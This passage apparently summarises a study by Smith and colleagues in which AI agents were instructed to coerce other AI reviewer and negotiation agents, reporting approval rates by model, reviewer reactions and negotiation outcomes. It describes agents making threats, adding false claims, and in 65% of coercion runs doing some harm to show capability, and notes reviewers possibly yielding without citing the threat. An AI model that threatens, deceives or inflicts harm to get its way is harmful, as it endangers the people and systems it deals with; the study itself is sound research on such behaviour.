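Making threats had little visible connection with success. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each got approval in 18% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 13%, and Grok 4.20 in 12%. Across the three review tasks, telling an agent to coerce raised approvals by about 6 percentage points. Part of the increase may have come from letting these agents keep trying after a rejection, since the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. Ordinary arguments and false claims often accompanied the threats and may also explain part of the increase.

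In 80% of the rejections that followed a threat, reviewers mentioned the coercion, and in 77% they said it had no bearing on their decision. When they approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have persuaded them, or may have let them give in without appearing to. In 65% of the coercion runs, the first agent did some harm to show what it could do, so a reviewer could suffer part of the harm whatever it decided.

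Refusal did more harm in the negotiation over meeting times. Agents told to coerce got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. These runs also allowed fewer messages, which may have increased the share without a deal.

Smith and colleagues did not measure whether refusal reduced the number of threats. Their attackers had instructions to coerce, and a rejection didn't end the attempt, so those that followed the instructions were undeterred by design.
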